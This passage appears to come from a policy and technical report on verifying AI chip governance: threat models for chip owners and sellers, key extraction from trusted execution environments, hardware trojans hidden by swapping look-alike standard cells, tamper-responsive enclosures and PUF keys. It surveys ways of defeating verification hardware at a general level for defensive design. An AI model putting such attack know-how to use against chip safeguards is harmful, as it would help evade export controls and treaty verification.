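A verifier can expect different attacks from the same suspect depending on which of the three rankings it uses. Suppose a data-centre company wants to move 5,000 chips to a barred customer and will spend $1 million on defeating the location check. Under CNAS's definitions, this is a covertly adversarial case, since the company hopes to keep buying chips. Under Ansari's ranking, the company is a commercial actor, and a verifier would mainly expect software attacks. RAND's ranking places it at OC3, with enough money for ten professionals to work for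 months, and they could use more than software attacks. A verifier who relied on the label "commercial" could therefore prepare for too weak an attack.

Ansari's ranking also puts all states together, although tamper evidence would deter only those that still want to hide their cheating.

### The owner as the suspect

In ordinary cloud security, the company that owns the chips is one of the defenders. It locks the building, vets the staff and watches for intruders, so an outsider has to get past these protections before touching a machine. RAND's definitions reflect this arrangement, since attackers at OC1 and OC2, and the outside groups at OC3, start with no access to the organisation they attack.

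In chip governance, the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, and the locks and guards that keep outside attackers away from the chip also keep the verifier out. An owner can work on a chip for years without interruption. It can practise on chips that have already failed, and if it ruins a working one, it loses only the price of that chip. A company with $1 million and its own chips therefore starts with roughly the access that an outside attacker at the OC3 level is trying to gain.

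The chip owner's government may help with the tampering. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, but warns that security will be much harder for organisations whose own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Under a treaty, the prover may be the state itself, which can order its companies to cooperate and punish employees who reveal the tampering.

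The incentive to cheat may also be stronger than it is in the cloud. A cloud company that stole one customer's data would risk losing all its customers, but O'Gara and colleagues think that secretly evading a governance mechanism could bring significant economic or military advantages. They warn that parts already in commercial use would become much bigger targets once governments relied on them, and that a successful attack could do much more harm.

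A registered chip has a named owner who must explain a broken seal or a missing key, whereas a hacker who breaks into somebody else's data centre may remain anonymous. The owner probably also wants to buy the next generation of chips. Covertly adversarial owners therefore have a strong reason not to tamper, as long as somebody checks the chips.

### What vendors leave out of their promises

Confidential computing vendors design mainly for cloud customers, so Nvidia can exclude sophisticated physical attacks from its security promises. An earlier RAND report, which Ansari quotes, found that the H100's security features were meant for clouds where several customers share machines, and that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

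According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), anyone who relies on current trusted execution environments has to assume that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access will not attack. A verifier in chip governance can't assume that the owner will not tamper with the chip, and a foreign buyer may be unwilling to assume that the manufacturer is honest.

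*BARE-AI* (2026) has similar exclusions. It proposes monitors inside an AI chip that would detect an attacker flipping bits in a model's weights. Its guarantees don't cover attackers who probe the silicon directly, and a hostile circuit inserted during design or manufacture could bypass the monitors. If an attacker takes over the trusted firmware, the monitors add nothing to the protection the chip already had.

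An exclusion like this means only that the vendor promises no protection against the attack, which may still be difficult. Researchers have carried out some of the excluded attacks with inexpensive equipment, as the next section describes. In Ansari's terms, vendors' promises cover many of the software attacks expected from companies, but little of what a well-resourced non-state group could do with physical access to a chip. A government that wanted more protection would have to persuade the manufacturer to accept a wider threat model and to test and fix its chips against it.

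### One chip or every chip

The cost of attacking *N* chips is roughly

*C*(*N*) = *F* + *cN*

where *F* is the one-off cost of working out the attack and *c* is the cost of repeating it on each chip. In a single-chip attack, *c* is substantial, perhaps because a technician has to open every chip. In a class break, *c* is close to zero, and one success defeats every chip of the model. Suppose *F* is $10 million, the whole budget of an OC4 operation. If *c* is $5,000, defeating 10,000 chips costs $60 million. If *c* is zero, it costs $10 million, or $1,000 per chip, and with 100,000 chips the figure falls to $100.

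A thief who steals a device key can impersonate only the chip it belongs to. The manufacturer's signing keys are used to authenticate all of its chips, so a thief who had them could make chips accept altered firmware, or issue certificates for fake chips simulated in software. A regulator's licensing key would be similarly valuable, because its holder could license every chip that requires that regulator's approval. A flaw in boot code permanently stored in the silicon would also affect every chip of that model, and the manufacturer could not correct it in chips it had already sold.

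An enclosure around the chip does not protect the manufacturer's and regulator's keys, because they are not in the prover's data centre. A thief would hack the organisation that holds them or recruit one of its employees, and intelligence agencies have experience with both. Before buying expensive enclosures, a verifier should find out how well the manufacturer guards its keys.

Attackers have different opportunities before and after a chip is sold. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) mostly associates attempts to infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour with chips in use. Hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits, are more of a risk during design and manufacture. A trojan can end up in every chip of a production run, but planting one requires someone inside the industry. The experts RAND consulted for its 2026 report considered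 hardware supply-chain attacks much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary access, manufacturing contacts or long-term presence.

Designers can make single-chip attacks more laborious. Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits through each chip. Each circuit works independently and enables essential logic only if it has recently received authorisation. By Ansari's account, 10,000 such circuits, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than 1% of an H100. A physical attacker would have to defeat many of these circuits on each chip.

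But if all the circuits are copies of one design, an attacker could use a single logical flaw to defeat every circuit on every chip. Petrie discusses alternative designs that a manufacturer could add in parallel to reduce this risk. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once each circuit has its own defences against physical attack.

### Would a state's attacks scale?

Ansari argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a highly capable attacker. Ansari gives no cost or time per chip, though the argument depends heavily on both. Suppose a state has 40 laboratory stations and wants to alter 10,000 chips. If each chip takes three days, the job takes 750 days, and the chips may be out of date before it ends. If practice cuts the time per chip to an hour, the job takes less than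 11 days of continuous work.

The claim is most convincing when the owner has to defeat the protection separately on every chip, as with well-designed offline licensing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules for AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A state that broke such rules using licensed chips would have to tamper with a great many of them, and many technicians would know.

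Other mechanisms, such as the fixed set and the guarantee processor's count, can fail after only a few devices are altered. A state could alter each device individually, using a method that would be too slow for thousands. An OC4 budget spread over ten devices allows $1 million for each.

The damage from a stolen device key depends on what the verifier checks. If it checks only that a reply comes from a genuine chip, an attacker can reuse the key for any number of nonexistent chips. An export authority with a registry would notice one chip answering in several places. Careful record-keeping can thus limit the damage to a single chip, and it costs much less than a better enclosure.

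A state might also attack a few chips physically to learn how to attack the rest through software. Its engineers could open one chip, study code that the manufacturer keeps secret, and find a flaw they could exploit on every chip of that model without opening another. O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers find it harder to locate a particular security feature as chips become more complex. That raises *F*, but a state can afford a high one-off cost. Ansari's claim therefore holds for the physical work itself but fails if that work reveals a common flaw.

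Ansari makes an exception for supply chain compromise, a threat whose seriousness depends on who makes the chips. A Chinese agency would have to infiltrate Nvidia or one of its suppliers to put a trojan in an Nvidia chip. It would not face that obstacle with chips that Chinese companies design and manufacture. An American verifier could therefore hardly rely on those chips' reports without some check on how they were made, and Chinese buyers have the same problem with Nvidia's chips.

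### When the buyer suspects the seller

A buyer might suspect the manufacturer, its suppliers and its government of tampering. They have access to the chip before the buyer does, and the manufacturer can sign new firmware for it after the sale. They may need few extra resources to alter the chip, because they already run the design process. If the tampering were discovered, the manufacturer could lose its foreign customers, though its government might consider the tampering worth that loss.

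Some features that reassure a verifier give a buyer grounds for suspicion. Secure boot makes the chip accept any firmware Nvidia signs, and an operating licence lets somebody abroad idle a customer's data centre. CNAS says that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a device. A licence the buyer knows about is not a backdoor, but the buyer has no easy way to confirm that the chip has no undisclosed functions.

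This distrust became public over the H20, a reduced-performance chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks and submit documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that they had kill switches or spyware, and argued that such features would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

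Neither side offered anything that an outsider could check. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had an interest in steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Nvidia had an interest in selling the H20 and backed its denial with only its own word, which a distrustful export authority would not accept from a buyer. Ordinary testing couldn't have settled the matter, because a hidden circuit may do nothing until it receives a particular signal. Infobae reported in 2026 that Nvidia had privately told a congressman it could track its chips. That doesn't contradict the denial, since locating a chip is different from controlling it, but it probably didn't reassure Beijing.

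By mid-August 2025, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, according to press reports. A seller's government has to take this reaction seriously, because a governance mechanism has no effect on chips that nobody buys.

Publishing the design, as the flexHEG reports propose, would answer part of the buyer's objection. The reports recommend existing open designs, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for the root of trust. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it. According to Baker and colleagues, one unsolved problem is how to compare a scan of a chip's layout with the code that describes the design. O'Gara and colleagues say that the complexity of modern chips makes trojans harder to find.

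If the scans are reliable, a buyer can check a sample. When a fraction *p* of the chips contains a trojan and the buyer scans *n* chips at random from a large shipment, the chance of missing it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a trojan is in every chip, the first chip scanned will contain it. If it is in one chip in a thousand, the buyer has to scan about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works best against the supply-chain attack that Ansari fears most, one that affects a whole production run. A seller who altered only a few chips bound for one laboratory would have a good chance of escaping detection.

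The buyer's scans also conflict with the verifier's tamper protection. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it can't distinguish a smuggler from a buyer looking for trojans. The two sides would have to set aside sample chips for scanning, and choose them in a way that prevents the seller from handpicking clean ones.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews countermeasures from design through manufacture and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their secrets, and neutral authorities would do the verifying, though rival states would still have to agree on which authorities are neutral.

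Dividing control of the signing keys would limit what the seller's government could do alone. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues propose requiring approval for certain training from all, or a majority, of an agreed group of governments. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Requiring unanimity would let any government block another's training by refusing to sign a licence, and would let an offending government veto a shutdown order against itself. A majority rule avoids both problems, but a country with few allies in the group might not accept it.

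Ansari reports that nobody has implemented a detailed shared-key design. Even a good one would restrict only commands that go through the signature check, which a trojan could bypass. Shared keys therefore protect the buyer only from the powers the seller discloses, and the buyer still needs open designs and scans to look for hidden ones.

Another approach avoids relying on either side's chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices outside the AI chip that both sides would vet, but expect that a determined state could circumvent them until research has progressed substantially. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, describes a system for existing AI hardware that needs no chip trusted by both sides and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. Confidential data would stay inside the monitored facility. The system could use seals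 and hardware signing keys, but it would also need guards, access controls and inspectors to make sure that the right devices are installed and correctly wired. Checking this is much easier than searching silicon for trojans, but the prover has to let the inspectors in.

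## Laboratory evidence on trusted hardware and altered chips

Researchers have run laboratory tests of two of the suspicions that divide owners, verifiers and buyers. One is that an owner with physical access to a chip could extract its key or make it sign false reports. The other is that somebody altered the chip before the buyer received it. Most of the tests used smartcards, server processors and older chips, because the proposed governed AI chips do not exist yet.

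### How a laboratory scores an attack

Payment cards and passports contain chips that have to keep secrets from whoever is holding them, and a governed AI chip would have to do the same. Manufacturers submit card and passport chips for evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products. A laboratory attacks samples of the chip and scores each successful attack by the effort it took, and the lowest score determines how resistant the chip is considered to be. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring rules for the European certification scheme in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Points depend mainly on time, expertise, inside knowledge of the design, the number of sample chips and the price of the equipment.

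Each attack gets two sets of points, which the laboratory adds together. "Identification" covers working out the attack and showing that it succeeds. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another chip, assuming that a new attacker has step-by-step instructions. The two phases correspond roughly to the one-off cost *F* and the repeat cost *c* in the earlier formula. A total of 31 or more is rated "high", 25 to 30 "moderate", 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", and 16 to 20 "basic". Anything lower gets no rating.

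Thiebeauld (2015), in *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?*, scored an attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure element, a small chip built to hold secrets. ENISA's 2025 tables give the same points:

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
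| Knowledge of the design | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Sample chips | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 17 | | 9 |

The sum is 26, or "moderate". In Thiebeauld's example the certificate required 31, so the chip fell five points short.

Six of the 26 points are for the attacker's need for information that the manufacturer shares with only a few of its staff. With a public design, the same attack would score 20 and the chip's rating would drop to "basic". The flexHEG reports call for public designs. Publication may expose flaws early enough to fix them, but an open design would need stronger physical protection to regain the lost points.

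ENISA also generally gives no exploitation points if the first attack reveals a master key that every chip of the model contains, because the second attacker receives the key with the instructions. Thiebeauld's attack would have scored only 17 if it had revealed such a key.

Even a "high" rating would not establish that a chip could withstand attacks by its owner. Suppose that one expert, with confidential design documents and a machine that costs more than €200,000, needs just over a month to work out an attack and can then repeat it in under a day. This attack scores 34 in ENISA's tables, so a chip with no easier weakness would earn the top rating. A group at RAND's OC3 level, with ten professionals and $1 million, could probably afford the attack if it could get the documents. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, and laboratories may extrapolate from partial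 results, whereas an owner can keep trying for years.

Scores also go out of date. Thiebeauld warned that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue, and ENISA revises its list of tools as they become cheaper and easier to get. A working group at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, lists "agentic AI" as a new topic for rating the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw. If AI agents shorten that time, existing scores will overstate how well products resist software attacks.

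### Attestation with the machine on the bench

Makers of server processors and AI accelerators exclude many physical attacks from their security guarantees, and researchers have recently shown how much this matters.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that researchers with physical access to a server compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data in use. The researchers also extracted secrets from Intel's equivalent products with equipment that cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that they were also able to break attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia's confidential computing uses the server processor as its trust anchor. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes how a privileged attacker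 with access to the motherboard could potentially read and alter protected data. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that an attacker with physical access might be able to run unauthorised code on the processor's security component. In 2026 research reported by Tom's Hardware, the operator of an AMD server could forge attestation reports without physical access.

The $1,000 figure is within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, a single hobbyist, but it covers only the equipment. The original researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, also needed expertise and time. In ENISA's scoring, equipment costing less than €10,000 adds at most three of the 31 points needed for a "high" rating. Most of the difficulty must therefore have been in working out the attack, and later attackers can learn from the published research.

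The failure SecurityWeek describes for AI chips began in the server processor next to the accelerator, so a location check that relies only on the accelerator's own key would not necessarily fail. Signed workload logs are more vulnerable because designs like EQTY Lab's also use the server processor's key to authenticate the record.

These results are strong evidence against building a governance scheme on today's trusted execution environments when the owner is the suspect, but much weaker evidence against purpose-built protection. AMD and Intel did not design these products to keep out someone with physical access to the inside of the server, so a verifier can't tell from these products' failure whether a secure enclosure would fail too.

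### What revocation can repair

AMD plans no mitigations for the October 2025 finding or the motherboard one because it says such attacks fall outside its threat model. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also called physical access out of scope. AMD considered the attack on its security component out of scope too, but in December 2025 it began releasing firmware fixes for that flaw as an extra layer of defence. AMD lists a "platform info bit" beside each fix, a status flag that should let a remote verifier check whether the machine has the fix.

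Besides renewing firmware, a manufacturer can revoke a leaked key by telling verifiers to reject its signatures. ENISA contrasts two smartcard systems to show when this works. In one system, each card holds only its own keys, and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, so an attack that needs a week to extract them is useless. In the other, every card holds keys that the whole system shares. An attack on one of those cards can be worthwhile even if it takes a year, because blocking the card doesn't stop the fraud.

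The first system depends on the cardholder reporting the loss. In chip governance, the chip's holder is the one suspected of copying the key, so he won't report it. The verifier has to detect the copy some other way, perhaps when one chip seems to respond from two places at once, and will keep accepting forged replies until then.

Once the verifier knows which key leaked, revoking it restores trust in the other chips, as long as the attack didn't make their keys easier to extract. Revocation can't restore trust in the compromised chip, and neither would a new key from the manufacturer, because the chip would still belong to someone who had already extracted the old one.

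Revocation also fails to solve the problem when the weakness is in the hardware. An owner who can extract a key with $1,000 worth of equipment can extract its replacement too. The manufacturer could revoke every key of that model, but then a company with 100,000 chips that have not been tampered with could no longer prove anything about them. No fix is planned for the October finding, so a verifier has to stop relying on the affected processors or control who has physical access to them.

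New firmware helps when the flaw is in code that the manufacturer can replace. The verifier must then reject the old version, since a dishonest owner has no reason to install the update. But if the owner copied the signing key beforehand, they can use it on a laptop to sign a report that falsely lists the new version. To prevent this, a chip can derive a new signing key from a permanent internal secret and the firmware version, so that the verifier can reject everything signed with the old key. This defence fails if the attacker has the permanent secret or has altered the root of trust.

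Neither remedy restores trust in earlier records. Suppose a verifier learns in June that a key leaked at some unknown time since January. If the key was used for a location check, the verifier can visit the building to find out where the chip is now. If it signed operation counts, the verifier can no longer rely on five months of records, and a training run that ended in March cannot be measured again. Early detection of a leak therefore matters more for a scheme that limits training than for one that only tracks location.

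### Comparing a chip with its design

Key protection can't reassure a buyer who suspects that the chip was altered before it left the factory. In principle, the buyer can compare the finished silicon with the design files. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in a 2023 study, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* summarises the work.

The team used chips from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means finer features. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and the original design files. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the files instead, and his colleagues looked for mismatches without knowing what he had changed or where. A comparison reveals the same mismatch whether the change is in the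 chip or the file.

The searchers prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand electron-microscope images of their lowest layers. Software then compared the images with the files, one standard cell at a time. Standard cells are ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation, and designers combine huge numbers of them to build a chip.

The search found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. Puschner called this "a very good rate", but roughly 93% of the flagged cells were harmless. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms that people or better software would have to rule out.

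Steffen Becker, who led the Bochum team, hoped that specialised microscopes, cleaner rooms and machine learning would catch the changes his team had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested part of this idea by reanalysing the same images to see whether the detection problems at 28 nanometres came from poor images or from the cells themselves.

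The researchers located the tiny vertical connections in each cell, which show up as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove dust and noise. They then scored how closely the dot patterns matched for every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, where 1 meant a complete match. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations but 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometres, as did one pair each at 40 and 90 nanometres.

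With better analysis of the old images, Dorschel and colleagues found all the changes that Moos had made, including the three that the first search had missed. They also had fewer false alarms in three of the four chip generations, but more at 65 nanometres. However, Moos had not picked the changes that would be hardest to see. An attacker who knows which cells look alike can swap those, and for the most similar pairs, even a flawless image of this kind would not reveal the swap.

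To show that such a swap could matter, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of a small open-source processor that gave ordinary programs full privileges. They concluded that images of the 2023 quality would not have revealed the changes.

This weakens the case for scanning a random sample of chips from a shipment. An inspector who misses an alteration because of dust on one chip will probably find it on the next, but will miss it on every chip if the altered cell looks identical to the correct one. Scanning more chips would then only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. Microscopes that show differences in how the factory treated the silicon might tell some of these cells apart, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

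### Designing chips that are easier to inspect

A much cheaper remedy is for the designer to identify the look-alike cells once, before manufacture, and avoid using them. An attacker at the factory could still insert one, but it would replace a cell that looks different, so the images would show the swap. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from their 28-nanometre processor design, its area grew by 0.013%, its power use rose by 0.022%, and its timing changed by 0.047%. The makers of governed chips could adopt this measure without waiting for a treaty.

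Comparing a chip with its design files would not reassure a Chinese buyer who distrusts Nvidia itself. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is honest and that the attacker swaps one standard cell for another at some point between design and the finished chip. If the designer includes a hidden function in the files, the chip will still match them. The buyer also has to obtain the files, which a chip company normally guards closely. The flexHEG proposal to publish the guarantee processor's design would remove that obstacle for that processor, but not for the AI chip beside it.

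Designers can also try to leave less room for a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, looked for weaknesses in chip layouts and fixed them before manufacture. Three experts acted as attackers and kept testing the defences. This kind of contest is a good way to test governance hardware because the attackers adapt instead of working from a fixed list of changes.

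The published images come from chips several generations older than leading AI accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which uses TSMC's 4N process. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as features shrink, but they had only one 28-nanometre cell library and none newer, so this is a hypothesis. The H100 package also contains stacks of memory, and images of the processor's lowest layers would not reveal a change elsewhere in the package.

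A buyer who scanned only the chips would miss a change to the circuit board. In a study for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, researchers at the German institute IHP showed officials where somebody could manipulate a laptop's main board. The changes were invisible to the naked eye, according to the science news service idw. An attacker who intercepts a shipment might find the board easier to alter than the chips.

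None of this work measures how often anyone tampers with chips in practice. The researchers made every alteration themselves, so a detection rate of 37 in 40 can't be used to estimate how many chips in data centres have been altered. That would require inspecting a random sample of delivered chips, and even a clean result would cover only the kinds of alteration that the method can detect. Electron-microscope inspection also typically destroys the chip, so a chip that passes usually can't be installed.

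### Testing a chip that nobody has built

Laboratories can't test most of the governance mechanisms until somebody builds prototypes. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attack, possibly by states, among the open challenges. Evidence from other products can mislead, because the attacks on server processors may make purpose-built protection look hopeless and the record of payment cards may make it look easier than it is.

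Thiebeauld attributed the cards' record partly to their simplicity. A secure chip is a closed product whose manufacturer can control its development, so a laboratory can examine all of it in depth. He thought this was impossible for mobile devices, which have more interfaces and are made by more companies. An H100, with 80 billion transistors and a lot of software, is probably more like a mobile device. A small guarantee processor might be more like a card, which is a good reason to keep it small.

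A scoring scheme for hardware inside a protective enclosure already exists. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) also scores attacks in two phases, and it can account for the window of opportunity an attacker needs. For a governed chip, the evaluators would have to assume that this window is unlimited, because the attacker owns the building. They would also need working samples. ENISA's smartcard rules allow "open samples", on which evaluators can bypass some of the defences to find weak points faster, and a manufacturer could supply these with its first prototypes.

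## Physical protection: standards, enclosures and tests

Banks use hardware security modules (HSMs), which are boxes or plug-in cards that must protect cryptographic keys even from someone who opens them. An HSM uses its keys on request, for instance to check a card payment, without releasing them. HSM makers have worked for decades on the problem that a governed AI chip would face, so their products are good evidence of what physical protection can do. The comparison is imperfect because an AI chip gives off far more heat and, unlike an HSM, can do valuable work without keys.

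### What certified devices must withstand

The main standard for HSMs is FIPS 140-3, which NIST, the American standards agency, issued for federal departments that use cryptography. It replaced FIPS 140-2 and sets four levels of security across eleven areas, including physical protection. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, and level 3 adds detection and response, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec. DataLocker, a maker of encrypted drives, says that at level 3 of FIPS 140-2, circuits erase any unencrypted keys when somebody opens a cover. For level 4, *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, an article by the vendor Utimaco, describes a foil that responds to mechanical or chemical intrusion by erasing sensitive data.

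| Level | Physical protection | What a verifier of AI chips would get from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | No protection from the owner |
| 2 | Tamper evidence | A broken seal that an inspector has to find |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase keys when somebody opens a cover | A chip that can no longer sign reports once the owner opens a cover |
| 4 | Active sensing that erases keys on mechanical or chemical intrusion | The same, even if the owner avoids the covers |

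Utimaco describes level 4 as the only level suited to places where nobody can guarantee physical security. Utimaco sells HSMs, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the description fits a chip in the prover's own building. At level 3, an owner might cut through a wall of the enclosure without opening the cover.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) reports that one HSM, the HP Atalla Ax160, treats any temperature outside −20 °C to 100 °C as an attack. The paper also describes the first generation of protective enclosures, in which circuits continuously measured the electrical resistance of a mesh of fine conductors. A break in the mesh triggered an alarm and erased the secrets. The sensors needed constant power, so the device carried batteries, which shortened its life and made it more sensitive to its surroundings.

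In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them. But the makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily tell a strong enclosure from one that no capable attacker has tried to open. Cambridge researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, through a software flaw, without breaching the enclosure. A governed chip could fail in the same way even if its enclosure were strong.

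A certificate also covers only what is inside the tested boundary. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that its chips can monitor for tampering and erase keys, but the equipment maker has to supply the coatings and enclosures and connect everything. A certified security chip on an open circuit board would therefore protect its own keys, but not a meter or a throttle elsewhere on the board.

### The flexHEG enclosure

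The flexHEG reports adapt this kind of protection to AI chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a single barrier surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor that checks the accelerator's work.

A thin conductor winds back and forth through the barrier, and a circuit continuously measures its capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge) or its resistance. A drill or blade that damages the conductor changes the reading. A small radio inside the enclosure can instead measure how signals bounce off the walls, but researchers had tested the prototype only against metal probes. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages, and extreme or suddenly changing temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner disconnects the power, and if the battery also fails,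 the enclosure responds as it would to an attack.

The response to tampering starts by erasing all secrets, including the device key. This protects location checks and signed operation counts, but the verifier still has to learn that the erasure happened. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate when the signal stops.

Erasure is enough for an HSM, because a thief who wanted its keys is left with nothing. A developer who wants to train a forbidden model can do so on an accelerator that has lost its keys. This is why promises about future use also require the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways:

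- Capacitors that charge during normal operation could release a destructive surge into the chip. The main chip needs no redesign, so a manufacturer could add them to existing products.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip and make its circuits depend on their staying open. This has to be part of the chip's design from the start.
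- A layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot and fast, could destroy critical parts of the chip. The result would be unmistakable, but the 2024 report warns of manufacturing complications and safety risks.

The 2024 report favours antifuses, partly because they are hard to reset, but leaves open whether a laboratory with automated equipment could repair them quickly. If it could, the enclosure would destroy chips only for owners who couldn't afford the repair.

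The designers have become less confident that enclosures can stop the strongest attackers. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, which leaves current products well short of the stated aim of resisting even highly motivated states. They had no good estimate of the cost per device, and without one a verifier can't tell whether a state could alter thousands of chips or only a few. Unpublished government work on hardware security may be further ahead, but Petrie and Aarne knew of it only through rumours.

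### Enclosures that supply their own key

A battery-powered enclosure can fail because its battery runs down. Some newer designs avoid this by never storing the key. They derive it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure that nobody can reproduce on purpose, so a hole in the enclosure changes the key.

Garb and colleagues analyse two prototypes. B-TREPID is an envelope measuring 18.5 by 9 cm and about 0.3 mm thick that wraps around a circuit board's casing. COVER uses the same principle but protects only the top or bottom of a board. The envelope has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 0.1 mm wide, with insulating plastic between them. Each crossing between electrodes in the two layers has a small capacitance that depends on chance variations in manufacturing. The device compares these capacitances in pairs to cancel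 differences that affect the whole sheet, which leaves 128 measurements.

At the factory, a processor turns the 128 numbers into a key and uses it to encrypt all the device's other keys. Each time the device starts, it measures the envelope again and recreates the key. A hole 0.3 mm across destroys two electrodes and removes about 80 of the estimated 560 bits of secret information in the measurements. The recreated key is then wrong, and the other keys stay unreadable. This protection doesn't depend on an alarm, and the device holds no usable key while the power is off.

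The difficulty is that repeated measurements never match exactly. Garb and colleagues used data from 115 COVER samples, in which the capacitance values varied with a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (fF). Noise in repeated measurements of one sample had a standard deviation of 1.7 fF. Suppose the processor sorts each value into steps 10 fF wide and stores a correction that centres it within its step. Noise would then push a value into the wrong step about 0.3% of the time. With 128 values, about a third of start-ups would produce at least one error and so a wrong key.

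Temperature makes this worse. Between 20 °C and 60 °C, some values moved by as much as 20 fF, or two steps in this example. Designers therefore add error correction, which recovers the original key from slightly wrong measurements. But drilling into the enclosure also changes the measurements, and a code that corrects for large temperature changes may also correct for a small hole. Garb and colleagues propose a code that corrects the changes expected from noise and heat without leaving an attacker enough information to recover the key. In their simulation, a 306-bit secret gave 100 bits of security, which is far too many to guess. This is good evidence for the code but not for the whole enclosure, because a simulated attacker only does what its designers expect.

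Petrie and Aarne see further problems for AI chips. Recreating a key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a PUF enclosure might need active sensors too. The key also exists in ordinary circuits while the device uses it, so the enclosure must stop anyone from reaching those circuits without first ruining the key.

PUF enclosures are more promising for attestation than for licensing, because losing a key doesn't stop an accelerator from calculating unless the key unlocks something it needs, such as its firmware. Even then, the firmware is the same on every chip of a given product model, so one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy that every owner could use.

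### Recognising a chip without a stored key

AI chips have manufacturing irregularities too, and software can measure some of them without any new hardware. These measurements could help with the main weakness of ping-based location verification, which is that it locates the device key and not necessarily the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose that a chip answer each challenge with a measurement of itself instead of a signature from a stored key.

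The test makes the chip's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip, and the recorded order serves as the fingerprint. Each challenge includes a number, called a seed, that changes the timing of the race, so an old answer doesn't work for a new seed. The manufacturer records the chip's answers to many secret seeds before selling it. The verifier later sends one of these seeds and compares the chip's answer with the record.

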